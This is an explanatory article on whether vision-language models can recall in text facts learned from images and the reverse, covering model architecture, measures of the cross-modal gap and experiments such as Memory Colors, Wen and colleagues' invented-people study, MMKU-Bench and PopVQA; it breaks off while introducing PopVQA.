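# Cross-modal recall in vision-language models: whether facts learned from images can be recalled in text, and the reverse

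## What it means to learn a fact in one modality and recall it in another

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes both text and images as input and answers in text, for example to describe a scene or read a chart. During training, it learns some facts from text and others from images. Text and images are two modalities, and cross-modal recall means using knowledge learned in one to answer a question asked in the other.

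Suppose a developer trains a personal assistant on a user's photographs, each labeled with the name of the person in it. Later the user describes someone in a message, with no photograph, and asks who it is. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) had this kind of use in mind when they tested how well such knowledge carries over between modalities in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*. They found that some knowledge carries over, but models usually recall less in the modality that training left out.

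Recall means producing a fact from the model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, rather than reading it from the input. If a VLM answers "10" when shown a photograph of a football jersey, it has read the number off the picture; to give the number without the picture, it must recall it.

### One picture and one sentence inside a model

Wen and colleagues used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, so it is a convenient example here. An input might be a photograph of a man with the question "What is this person's name?"

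The photograph first goes to an image encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the encoder has about 417 million parameters and takes images of 896 by 896 pixels. It cuts the image into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches then reduces the 4,096 vectors to 256, and that a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) brings each one to the width the language model uses.

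A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 262,000. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token. The 256 picture vectors and the few word vectors form one sequence, which the backbone, the language model inside the VLM, processes together.

In the 4-billion-parameter version, the backbone is a stack of 34 transformer blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). In attention, each position in the sequence collects information from other positions, so the vector for the word "name" can take up something from the patches that show the face. The MLP then works on each position separately. As *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) explains, a block adds its result to the existing vector and does not replace it:

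vector after the block = vector before the block + what the block computes

After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier research on text-only models, which found that MLPs in the early layers take in the vectors for a subject's name and produce information about that subject. Picture vectors pass through the same MLPs in Gemma 3, so the design allows a picture to reach a fact that the model learned from text. However, the picture vectors may arrive in a form that those MLPs cannot use. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) compared picture and text vectors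 in GLM-5.2, a text model to which they had added an image encoder. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The similarity between the average picture vector and the average text vector was 0.02 on entering the backbone, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, near the end.

### Types of model

VLMs differ in how the picture reaches the backbone and in when the backbone first meets pictures. Both affect what cross-modal recall requires.

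An adapter-based VLM has three parts, which *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) lists as a pretrained image encoder, a pretrained language model and a small adapter that carries vectors from the encoder to the language model. Developers may train only the adapter or also update the language model. Lee and colleagues trained only the adapter, which had 50 million parameters, and left the 743-billion-parameter language model, GLM-5.2, unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, the combined model scored 56.8%, against 42.3% without the images. In a VLM like this, every fact in the language model came from text, and an image can only help the model retrieve it.

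Cross-attention VLMs keep the picture vectors outside the text sequence and use extra attention layers to let the text positions look up information in the picture. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes placing such a layer after every fourth ordinary attention layer, which adds about 100 billion parameters to the largest model. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) point out that in the standard design the picture vectors never pass through the backbone's MLPs, so the layers do not refine them. Only the text positions can carry visual information into the MLPs. They also note that most recent VLMs insert the picture vectors into the text sequence instead, as Gemma 3 does.

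A native VLM learns from images and text together from the start. It can still have a separate image encoder, though many people assume otherwise. Venhoff and colleagues class Gemma 3 as native, for example, and Google DeepMind pretrained it on a mixture of images and text using a separate encoder whose weights stayed fixed. Most Gemma 4 models have a separate encoder too. The exception, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), is the 12-billion-parameter model, which passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single learned matrix straight into the backbone. The early layers of this model do the encoder's work instead. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that the model's vectors for an image hardly changed with the accompanying caption until about layer 12 of 48.

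A unified multimodal model, such as BAGEL or Janus-Pro, reads images and generates both text and images. Most VLMs, including the Gemma models, produce only text, so experiments that teach a fact by having a model draw it need a unified model.

Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Venhoff and colleagues class Qwen2.5-VL as adapter-based, while An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, count it as native. Usage of "early fusion" varies even more. An and colleagues use it for models without independent encoders, whereas *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies it to LLaVA, which has a separate encoder and which An and colleagues give as an example of late fusion. For questions about recall, it is more useful to check the training history, especially whether the backbone learned its facts from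 text before it was trained on images.

### Measuring the gap

In these experiments, a fact is a link between an entity, an attribute and a value. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented example of Arvenbrock (the entity), whose jersey number (the attribute) is 10 (the value). The cue is the part of a question that identifies the entity, which may be a name, a description or a picture.

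The source modality is the one in which the model learned the fact, and the target modality is the other one, in which the experimenter tests recall. The cross-modal gap is accuracy in the source modality minus accuracy in the target modality. In one of Wen and colleagues' runs, a model learned people's names from written descriptions. It then named the right person from every new description, an accuracy of 1.00, but from only 35% of new photographs:

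gap = 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points

ratio = 0.35 ÷ 1.00 = 0.35

The gap is an imperfect measure of transfer because it also depends on how much the model has learned. If target accuracy were always 35% of source accuracy, a model with a source accuracy of 0.40 halfway through training would have a target accuracy of 0.14 and a gap of 26 points. When source accuracy reached 1.00, the gap would be 65 points, even though transfer had become no worse.

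For this reason, Wen and colleagues also plot target accuracy against source accuracy and measure the slope of the line. This slope, the transfer rate, is how much target accuracy rises for each unit increase in source accuracy. A model with no gap would follow the diagonal. The slope equals the simple ratio only when the line passes through the origin. Suppose the model above had earlier scored 0.60 in the source modality and 0.15 in the target modality. Its transfer rate between the two stages would be (0.35 − 0.15) ÷ (1.00 − 0.60), or 0.50, compared with a simple ratio of 0.35.

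Both measures also need a comparison with guessing. A target accuracy of 0.35 is far above chance when the model must pick one name out of a hundred, but it would be below chance on a question about size from Li and colleagues' experiments, where guessing succeeds half the time.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Researchers use at least three kinds of experiment to study knowledge across modalities, and the results do not measure the same thing.

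| Test | How the model learned the fact | What the experimenter asks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Train in one modality, test in the other | From images only or from text only, as input | The same question, with the cue in the other modality |
| (b) Name or picture | Unknown, usually from ordinary pretraining | A question about a well-known entity, first named and then shown |
| (c) Draw, then tell | As an image that the model learned to generate | A question in text, with no image |

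Wen and colleagues' experiment is of type (a). They trained one model on photographs of invented people and another on written descriptions of them, then tested each model on both. The model always had to give the person's name in text, and only the cue changed. A low score in the target modality can therefore have more than one cause. A model that has only read about someone must recognise that person in a photograph for the first time, and it may fail to match the photograph to the description before it can recall the name.

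In test (b), the experimenter does not control where the fact came from. Venhoff and colleagues asked VLMs questions about images from Wikipedia, such as which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, with a photograph of the glacier. They first asked the VLM to identify what the image showed and discarded the question if it could not. They then compared the VLM's answer with that of a language model given the name in text. For the adapter-based models, the language model was the original text-only backbone.

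The first step is necessary because a wrong answer about a picture may mean that the model had trouble recognising the entity or that the fact is missing from its weights, as *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) discusses. Even with that check, test (b) does not show that knowledge moved from one modality to another during training, because the model may have seen the glacier in thousands of articles and captioned photographs. The test measures how well the model can recall what it knows when given a picture.

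Test (c) needs a unified model. Li and colleagues trained theirs on prompts such as "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey", each paired with a picture of a jersey bearing the number 10. The prompts never mentioned the number. They then asked the model in text what number was on the jersey. They call the share of correct answers textual accessibility. They also measured visual accessibility, the share of facts that appear correctly in the images the model generates, which shows whether the model learned the fact. A model may draw the number correctly and still fail to state it, a failure that an earlier paper named modal aphasia.

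The main difference between (a) and (c) is the role of the image. In (a) the image is an input, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct text more likely, so the model never has to reproduce the picture. In (c) the model learns to produce the image, and the training error comes from the picture itself. A second difference is that the names in Wen and colleagues' test existed as text throughout, whereas the number 10 on the jersey existed only as pixels until the experimenter asked for it in words. Scores from the two tests should not be compared, even if both papers describe transfer from images to text.

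### Teaching a model something new

Tests (a) and (c) require knowing exactly what the model knew beforehand. If a model is shown pictures of red apples and then says in text that apples are red, this is not evidence of cross-modal recall, because the model had already read that fact many times. Experimenters therefore invent people and objects. Li and colleagues set theirs in a fictional "MagicWorld" and used a language model to check that neither the names nor the captions hinted at the answers. They also kept the possible values roughly balanced, so that a model could not score well by always giving the most common one.

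For each person, Wen and colleagues also tested the model with a photograph and a description that it had not seen in training. Otherwise, the model could appear to know the person when it had only memorised which name goes with a particular file.

Experimenters usually teach the new facts through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of examples. Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. LoRA also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, which was 1 in Wen and colleagues' settings. The narrow dimension is the rank, which they set to 32. If W had 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it would contain about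 6.6 million numbers, while B and A together would contain about 164,000, or 2.5% as many.

Fine-tuning gives the experimenter control, but models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. A model may store a fact differently after a few hundred fine-tuning updates than after repeated encounters during pretraining, so the cross-modal recall gap in a fine-tuned model is not a direct estimate of the gap for facts learned in pretraining.

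Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, for example because a person has asked a company to remove their data. One common method reverses the usual training step to make the correct answer less likely. Wen and colleagues found this method hard to control and damaging to the model's general performance, so they instead retrained the model with different names for the same people and measured how far accuracy on the original names fell.

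### Memory Colors, an early test

Before current VLMs existed, researchers were already asking whether models could recall in text what they had learned from images. *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (Norlund, Hagström and Johansson, 2021) tested this with the typical colours of familiar things, such as the yellow of a lemon. Its test, Memory Colors, has 109 items and 11 possible colours. Eleven people chose a colour for each item, and the test includes only items on which at least eight of them agreed. On average, these people matched the majority answer 93.7% of the time.

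Lemons are real, so the researchers had to control the training text instead of inventing entities. They started with 4.7 million captions for 2.9 million images, then made a second version by removing every caption that contained both an object word and a colour word from the test, about 6% of the total. A model trained on the filtered version should have to learn from the pictures that lemons are yellow.

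They trained two models on each version. The first, BERT-base, is a text model that fills in missing words, and it was trained only on the captions. The second, CLIP-BERT, was the same model but also received image vectors from CLIP, a pair of networks that places images and text in a shared space. They then tested CLIP-BERT with text alone, with text plus an "imagined" image, and with text plus a real image of the object. The imagined image was a vector that CLIP's text network produced from the question.

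| Model and question | All captions | Filtered captions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, text alone | 0.724 | 0.460 |
| CLIP-BERT, text alone | 0.744 | 0.541 |
| CLIP-BERT, text and imagined picture | 0.870 | 0.733 |
| CLIP-BERT, text and real picture | 0.876 | 0.785 |

With all the captions, training on pictures appeared to add only two points to text-only recall, because the captions already gave most of the colours. With the captions filtered, the difference was eight points, or about nine of the 109 items, which could be attributed to the pictures. The effect is modest, and changing the wording of the question moved each of the two scores by a similar amount (standard deviations of six and eight points).

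The filter also let through some information about colour, since BERT-base's score rose from 0.252 before any of this training to 0.460 after training on the filtered captions. Norlund and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from synonyms that the filter missed, or that it may already have contained the knowledge and needed training to express it.

Imagination did much better, raising accuracy on the filtered version to 0.733, but this result calls for more caution than the others because the filter applied only to the captions in this experiment. CLIP had already learned to match images with other captions, which presumably still contained colour words, and some of the answers may have come from that earlier training.

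These models were small by current standards. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, roughly a quarter as many as the image encoder alone in Gemma 3, and it fills in single words, whereas a current VLM writes whole answers. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) returned to the idea of imagination with Qwen 2.5 VL, a 7-billion-parameter VLM. It found that the model could use visual features when given a picture but did not seem to form a useful visual representation of a problem from text alone.

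## Training on images or descriptions alone and testing on both

Wen and colleagues avoided the leaks that affected Memory Colors by inventing the people their models would learn about. Their study, released as a preprint in June 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year, is still the most direct test of whether a model can learn a name from photographs and recall it from a written description, or the reverse.

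### The invented people

The dataset has 100 people. Each has a name, a three-digit favourite number (used in a separate experiment on chained facts), and 100 photographs and 100 written descriptions for training. Another photograph and another description of each person are kept for testing.

Wen and colleagues built each person from ten attributes. Demographic identity, such as Korean or Saudi, has eight options, gender has two, age range has three and background has twelve. Clothing type, clothing colour, accessory, hairstyle, hair colour and facial expression have seven each. One example in the paper is a laughing Nigerian man with long red hair, glasses and a pink button-down shirt, standing in front of mountains.

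They generated each photograph by giving the list of attributes to Imagen 3, a Google image generator. They then gave the photograph and the same list to Gemini 2.0, a Google VLM, and told it to describe the person as one would describe a friend, so that someone else could easily recognise them. The description had to include every attribute on the list.

The instructions to Imagen 3 contain no reference picture, so nothing in them keeps a person's face the same from one photograph to the next. "The same person" here means someone with the same list of attributes, and the photographs may look like different actors wearing the same costume and wig. Photographs of a real person would show the same face in different clothes.

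Each training example was a photograph or a description of a person, followed by a question asking for the person's name. Wen and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on photographs and another on descriptions, then tested each copy on both.

### Names cross over better from photographs

The table shows the share of the 100 people that each model named correctly from material it had not seen in training.

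| Trained on | New descriptions | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| Photographs | 0.62 to 0.68 | 1.00 |

The ranges in each row cover three training runs. The models also learned the favourite numbers, in a different way in each run, but this had little effect on the results for names.

Both models therefore transferred a good deal, but unevenly. The gap between the two tests was about 65 points after training on descriptions and 32 to 38 points after training on photographs. A difference in test difficulty does not explain this, because each model scored 1.00 on the test in its own modality.

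With 100 test items, chance has a noticeable effect on the scores. The standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p) ÷ 100), which for 0.35 gives

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 100) = 0.048

or about 5 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.44. For a score of 0.65 the error is the same and the interval is 0.56 to 0.74. The formula gives an error of zero for a perfect score, which is misleading, but a model that names all 100 people correctly probably has a true accuracy above 97%.

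The difference between the two directions is about 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it is very unlikely to be due to which photographs and descriptions happened to be in the test. The smaller differences within each row are not reliable enough to rank the models. For example, image-trained models scored 0.62, 0.64 and 0.68 on descriptions, but that order is not informative. Repeating the runs did little to make the scores more precise, because every run used the same 100 people and the same test items.

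### More passes, more variety and larger models

In the simplest version of the experiment, the model trained repeatedly on a single photograph or description of each person. When trained on photographs, it began to overfit after about 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Further training fitted it more closely to those particular pictures but didn't help it name people in new ones.

Wen and colleagues then gave the model a different photograph or description of each person in every epoch. This need not change the number of training steps, but the model can no longer succeed by memorising one file. Accuracy rose in both the source and target modalities, while the slope, or transfer rate, stayed about the same.

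Other work supports the finding that variety and repetition matter for learning the facts in the first place. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined datasets used to study unlearning in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*. Two of the datasets have only one image of each invented person, and models trained on them had mostly failed to learn names and other personal details. In a small experiment with one invented person, exact recall improved greatly as the researchers raised the number of question-and-answer examples from 20 to 200. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability, generally fell up to 160 examples and then jumped at 180, which they interpreted as overfitting.

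A model that has barely learned its facts can also show a small cross-modal gap, but Wen and colleagues' main results do not have this problem because source accuracy was 1.00.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The larger models learned more names and were more accurate in both modalities, but for any given level of source accuracy they carried over about the same proportion as the smaller model. All three sizes use the same image encoder, so this comparison varies the backbone but cannot show whether a better encoder would help.

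Knowledge from ordinary pretraining gives a rough comparison. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, collected 1,090 cultural concepts, including regional dishes and musical instruments such as the nadaswaram. They asked models to define each concept from its name and to name it from a picture.

| Smallest and largest model | Defined from the name (%) | Named from a picture (%) | Points gained on pictures per point gained on names |
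|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 54.2 and 82.8 | 31.9 and 43.1 | 0.39 |
| InternVL3.5, 4B and 38B | 35.7 and 60.9 | 18.6 and 25.7 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 56.2 and 77.4 | 34.6 and 36.3 | 0.08 |

The last column is the ratio of the two gains. It is not a transfer rate in Wen and colleagues' sense, because nobody controlled which concepts appeared in the models' training images and which in their training text, and defining a nadaswaram is a different task from naming one. Still, the ratio differs a great deal among the three families. A slope that holds across three sizes of Gemma 3 may well be specific to Gemma 3 and how Google trained it, and there is little reason to expect the same slope in other families.

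### Problems with the slope

A constant slope would be useful because one number would describe how well a model transfers, regardless of how long it trained or how large it is. Wen and colleagues' own results do not quite fit a constant slope, because target accuracy keeps rising after source accuracy has reached its ceiling. From that point, a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy is vertical, and the slope has no meaningful value.

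A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that training stores every name with strength s, and that the VLM recalls a name when s exceeds a threshold. Some people are easier to recall than others, so the thresholds for the source test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Recall in the other modality is harder, so its thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 3.

| Memory strength s | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
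|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Up to s = 1.0, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of one third. After that, source accuracy stays at 1.00 while target accuracy more than doubles. The memories get stronger without changing in kind, but source accuracy cannot reflect this because it is already at its maximum.

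If something like this is going on, a score of 0.35 would depend partly on when training stopped, so it would be wrong to conclude that about a third of the knowledge transfers and the rest can't. Two models that both score 1.00 in the source modality could also have memories of quite different strength, and comparing their target scores would mix up better transfer with longer training. But the real curve might level off well short of 0.80. The hurdles are invented, so testing this would take much longer training runs.

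The probability the model assigns to the correct name would be a better measure than accuracy for this purpose. It keeps changing after the correct name becomes the most likely one, so it would show how much the memories strengthen after accuracy stops changing.

Sampling error also makes the slope uncertain. Suppose source accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.80 while target accuracy rises from 0.14 to 0.28, a slope of 0.35. With 100 test items and independent errors, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.14 from the target scores alone. The uncertainty is smaller when the line is fitted to many stages of training instead of two, and errors partly cancel when the same items are used at each stage. Even so, slopes described as "about the same" could differ moderately between the three model sizes.

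### Matching a photograph to a description

The most serious objection to the experiment is that the target test measures matching as well as recall. If a description-trained model cannot match the person in the photograph to the right description, its score drops even if it remembers every name perfectly.

Let M be the share of test items for which the model can make the match, and R the share of those for which it then recalls the name. Ignoring lucky guesses,

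target accuracy = M × R

One score cannot determine two unknowns. The table shows how often recall would have to succeed after a match, for different values of M.

| Share of items matched (M) | Recall needed to reach 0.35 | Recall needed to reach 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.00 | impossible |

If only 35% of the photographs could be matched to a description, the description-trained model would have no recall problem. Whether it has one therefore depends heavily on how much of a person's appearance the descriptions capture.

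Descriptions of real faces would often contain too little detail to identify the person. *Face2Text* (2018), a collection of face descriptions written by people, notes that people often describe a face by its distinguishing physical features or by a passing emotional state. One of its examples reads, in full, "Double chin and an unhappy face." That would fit many people, and the same person might look cheerful in the next photograph.

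The invented people are much easier to match because their descriptions list the attributes that define them. If each attribute is drawn evenly and independently, there are 48 combinations of identity, gender and age range, so each person would share all three with about two of the other 99 people on average. Adding hair colour reduces this to 0.3 people, and adding clothing colour reduces it to 0.04. A model that reads these five plain attributes correctly from a photograph should therefore nearly always be left with one candidate. If it misread one or two, it could still use the others to narrow the choice.

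The test scores also indicate that a description or a photograph alone contains enough information to identify a person. The description-trained model named everyone correctly from new descriptions, and the image-trained model did equally well on new photographs. However, the models may have relied on different details, such as an unusual phrase in the descriptions or the exact look of a background in the photographs.

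The image-trained model's score on descriptions is a stronger argument that failed matches don't explain all of the text-to-image gap. The model named 62% to 68% of people from descriptions, so it must have been able to match at least about that many of them to what it had seen. Suppose M is similar in the other direction. With M at 0.65, the description-trained model would recall the name in only 54% of the cases where it could make the match. Failed matches would then account for 35 of the 65 missing points, and failed recall for the other 30.

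This estimate assumes that M is similar in both directions, which may not be true. The image-trained model saw 100 photographs of each person and had to connect them with one description, while the description-trained model read 100 descriptions and had to connect them with one photograph. If Imagen 3 left out the glasses in that photograph, or made the hair brown instead of the listed red, the model had no other photograph to use. Some attribute lists may also be contradictory, since "bald" is one of the hairstyles and the published options don't rule out a bald person with pink hair.

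In one of the favourite-number runs, the model learned names from descriptions and numbers from photographs. It then gave the correct number for every new photograph but the correct name for only 36% of them. This rules out a cruder version of the objection, that the photographs are too alike to tell apart. The model could distinguish all 100 people by their photographs, but it often failed to connect a person's photograph with their description.

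An experimenter could easily measure M directly by showing Gemma 3, before any fine-tuning, one test photograph and 100 descriptions, one for each person, and asking which description fits. The model would not need to recall anything, so its accuracy would reasonably estimate the ceiling that matching puts on the target test. The same test with one description and 100 photographs would estimate the ceiling in the other direction. Long inputs can themselves cause errors, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with smaller groups.

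The preprint by Wen and colleagues does not report such a matching test, nor does the abstract of the NeurIPS version mention one. Without such a test, the 65-point gap is best treated as an upper limit on how much recall fails.

The objection would be even harder to answer with a more realistic dataset. Kwon and colleagues made 100 images of each of their 20 invented people, starting from one "anchor" picture. They varied the pose, clothes and background, and used ArcFace, a face-recognition network, to discard images in which the face differed too much from the anchor. Identifying someone across these images is closer to how people recognise one another, but a written description would have to identify the person by face alone. A model might then fail the target test mainly because faces are hard to describe in words. Wen and colleagues' artificial people are therefore better for separating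 recall from matching.

### Possible reasons for the asymmetry

In their conclusions, Wen and colleagues report that photographs transfer better than descriptions but do not explain why. This might be partly because matching a photograph to a set of descriptions is harder than matching a description to a set of photographs. The model may also attach the name to different things depending on whether it trains on photographs or descriptions.

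Descriptions of a person repeat many of the same words, so a model can do well in training by connecting the name with a phrase like "pink button-down shirt", which does not appear in a photograph of the shirt. In photographs of the person, the pixels change each time but the shirt, glasses and hair colour remain. On this account, training on photographs pushes the model to rely on these attributes, which it can also find in a description.

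Some evidence suggests that VLMs turn pictures into nameable things. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), researchers taught models arbitrary names for shapes, including object names, human names and random strings, then asked which of several shapes matched a reference shape. In their written reasoning, the models compared names rather than outlines. For example, they labeled both the reference and choice D a "brick", so they chose D. If Gemma 3 treats photographs of people the same way, much of what it learns from them would already be close to words.

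Text does not seem to become picture-like to the same degree. *A failure of Imagination* compared two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models they were built from. The researchers gave the models code for drawing rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each it would draw. The VLMs did no better than the text-only models. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors, to recover the number of shapes. The probes worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so training on images had added no detectable visual structure to the models' representations of the code. However, counting shapes from coordinates is very different from reading that someone has red hair, and neither model was a Gemma.

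*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) used the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as Wen and colleagues, but its results are more favourable to a shared representation. The researchers took the model's internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and adjusted an image until it produced a vector pointing in a similar direction. If GPT-5 could recognise Jupiter in the resulting image, the word and the picture must have had something in common inside Gemma 3. The researchers found such alignment from the first layer on, but it was patchy. Without a hint about the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable.

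These findings suggest that Gemma 3 has shared representations of words and pictures for familiar things, such as "glasses" and "red hair". Whether a newly learned name becomes linked to those representations is a separate question. Wen and colleagues also found evidence that a model trained on photographs associates names with details it does not need. They wrote each person's favourite number on the training photographs, although the model only had to give the name. They then wrote either the correct number or another person's number on test photographs and compared the model's loss (the error measure used in training) on the name. After 100 epochs, the loss distinguished correct numbers from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.70, where 0.50 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

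Training on images might also change how a model handles information in general. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) trained a model on an artificial task involving coloured shapes, first with images and then with text. On harder text problems, the model reached an average accuracy of 69.5%, with a standard error of 3.3 points across 12 runs, clearly above a model trained only on text. The paper attributes the improvement to images correcting shortcuts in how the model ties properties to objects. That would fit the asymmetry, but this model had plenty of further text training before the final test, while Wen and colleagues' image-trained model had none with the names. The explanation based on wording is simpler and could be tested by varying the vocabulary of the descriptions much more widely. If it is right, text-to-image transfer should improve.

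### Tests with other models and real entities

Wen and colleagues used only Gemma 3, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of their experiment with another model family. The nearest equivalent is *MMKU-Bench*, in which Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) taught facts about real entities to two VLMs, InternVL2.5 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion).

They used two kinds of facts. To make "updated" facts, they took questions about pictures that both models already answered correctly and had GPT-4o invent a different answer. For example, an animal's habitat might change from Canada to Germany. "Unknown" facts are about people, films, games and so on that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025.

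Each lesson has an image version, which shows a picture and refers to "this flower" or "this person" instead of giving the name, and a text version, which gives the name without a picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after full fine-tuning, which can change all of the model's weights.

| Facts and model | Image lesson, image test | Image lesson, text test | Text lesson, image test |
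|---|---|---|---|
| Updated, InternVL2.5 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Updated, Qwen2.5-VL | 38.4 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Unknown, InternVL2.5 | 17.4 | 13.7 | 11.7 |
| Unknown, Qwen2.5-VL | 18.2 | 13.6 | 14.7 |

For updated facts, training on text transferred to images better than training on images transferred to text in both models, which is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. The same was true when Fu and colleagues used LoRA, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 27.0% on images after training on text and 15.7% on text after training on images. For unknown facts, the differences were small and went in opposite directions in the two models.

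Fu and colleagues did not test text lessons with text questions, so the gap for text lessons is unknown. But the two kinds of lesson can be compared on the same image test. For updated facts, InternVL2.5 scored 79% as high after text lessons as after image lessons, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 84% as high. The same ratio for Wen and colleagues' invented people is only 35%.

A likely reason for the difference is how easily each model could match an image to the corresponding text. The models could already answer questions about pictures of the animals and buildings in the updated set, so they presumably recognised most of them. Training on text about a particular bird then only has to change one fact about something the model can already identify by sight. Wen and colleagues' model had not been taught any such connection between a description and a photograph. In the opposite direction, Fu and colleagues'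 image training left out the name, so the model had to supply the name itself for the training to affect its answers to later text questions.

This explanation only partly fits the results for unknown facts. A model that has only read about a new actor cannot recognise the actor's face, yet scores on images still rose from about 5% before training to 12% or 15% after text lessons. Some of this gain may come from better guessing, since the lessons also teach what kinds of answers are common. A control in which the picture showed the wrong person would help to show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

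Scores were also low throughout. Even when trained and tested on images, the models learned fewer than 40% of the updated facts, whereas Wen and colleagues' models named every person. The results are better evidence that the asymmetry can change direction than of its size.

A model can also learn to name a concept from an image without learning to recall its visible features from the name. Nikandrou and colleagues took 796 cultural concepts that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had failed to name from a picture, and taught it each name separately from one image. After they fine-tuned the last layer of the backbone, the model could name every training image, and it named a different image of the same concept 62% of the time. When they gave it the name in text and asked about the concept's visible features, such as its shape or material, it scored 20.7%. It scored 22.0% when they fine-tuned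 only the module between the encoder and the backbone, which isn't used for text-only questions, so learning the name from a picture had not helped the model answer them.

In a sample of answers to these text questions before and after editing, 43 changed from wrong to right, 34 from right to wrong, and 393 stayed the same. This appears much worse than the 62% to 68% that Wen and colleagues found for image-to-text transfer, but the tasks differ. Their model had seen 100 photographs of each person and always had to produce the name. Nikandrou and colleagues' model learned from one picture, with the name as the answer, and was then given the name as the cue in the test. Evidently, a model can learn to name something it sees without being able to describe its appearance from the name alone.

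## Asking about a known entity by picture instead of by name

Other experiments test whether a VLM can recall a fact it learned in pretraining when shown a picture of a real entity. Researchers ask the same question about the entity twice, once giving its name and once showing its picture.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) give the example of Stonehenge in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They asked LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, an adapter-based VLM from 2023, what year Stonehenge was legally protected, and it correctly answered 1882. When they showed it a photograph of Stonehenge and asked the same question about "the landmark in the image", it answered 1970.

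### Recognition comes first

If the model did not recognize Stonehenge in the photograph, its wrong answer is not evidence that it failed to recall the date. This resembles the earlier problem of matching photographs to descriptions but is easier to solve, because the experimenter can score the model only on entities it names correctly from the picture.

Comparing a model's scores with names and pictures can be very misleading without checking whether it recognises what is pictured. Nikandrou and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 encyclopedic questions about cultural concepts, such as where people commonly play the nadaswaram at weddings. It scored 67.7% when given the concept's name and 40.2% when given a picture, a drop of 27.5 points. But it could name the concept in only 44.6% of the pictures. If GPT-5.2 had to recognise a concept to answer, its score with pictures would have been about 44.6%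 even with perfect recall, so failed recognition would explain at least 23 of the 27.5 points.

The estimate is rough because a model can sometimes answer without being able to name what is pictured. For example, it might guess the region from a long wooden wind instrument and South Indian musicians. Some of the 40.2% would then come from concepts that GPT-5.2 did not recognise, and its recall on the others would be worse than the estimate implies.

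### PopVQA

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) introduces PopVQA, a dataset built to separate recognition from recall. It has 15,395 entity-image pairs. About 64% of the entities are celebrities, 18% are landmarks, 15% are paintings and 4% are brand logos. The researchers chose entities with popular Wikipedia pages because models were more likely to recognise them, and wrote at least two questions about each using facts from Wikidata, a public database. In the visual version of "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?", "the subject of this image" replaces his name.

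They first asked each model to name the subject of every picture, then tested it only on the entities it had named correctly.

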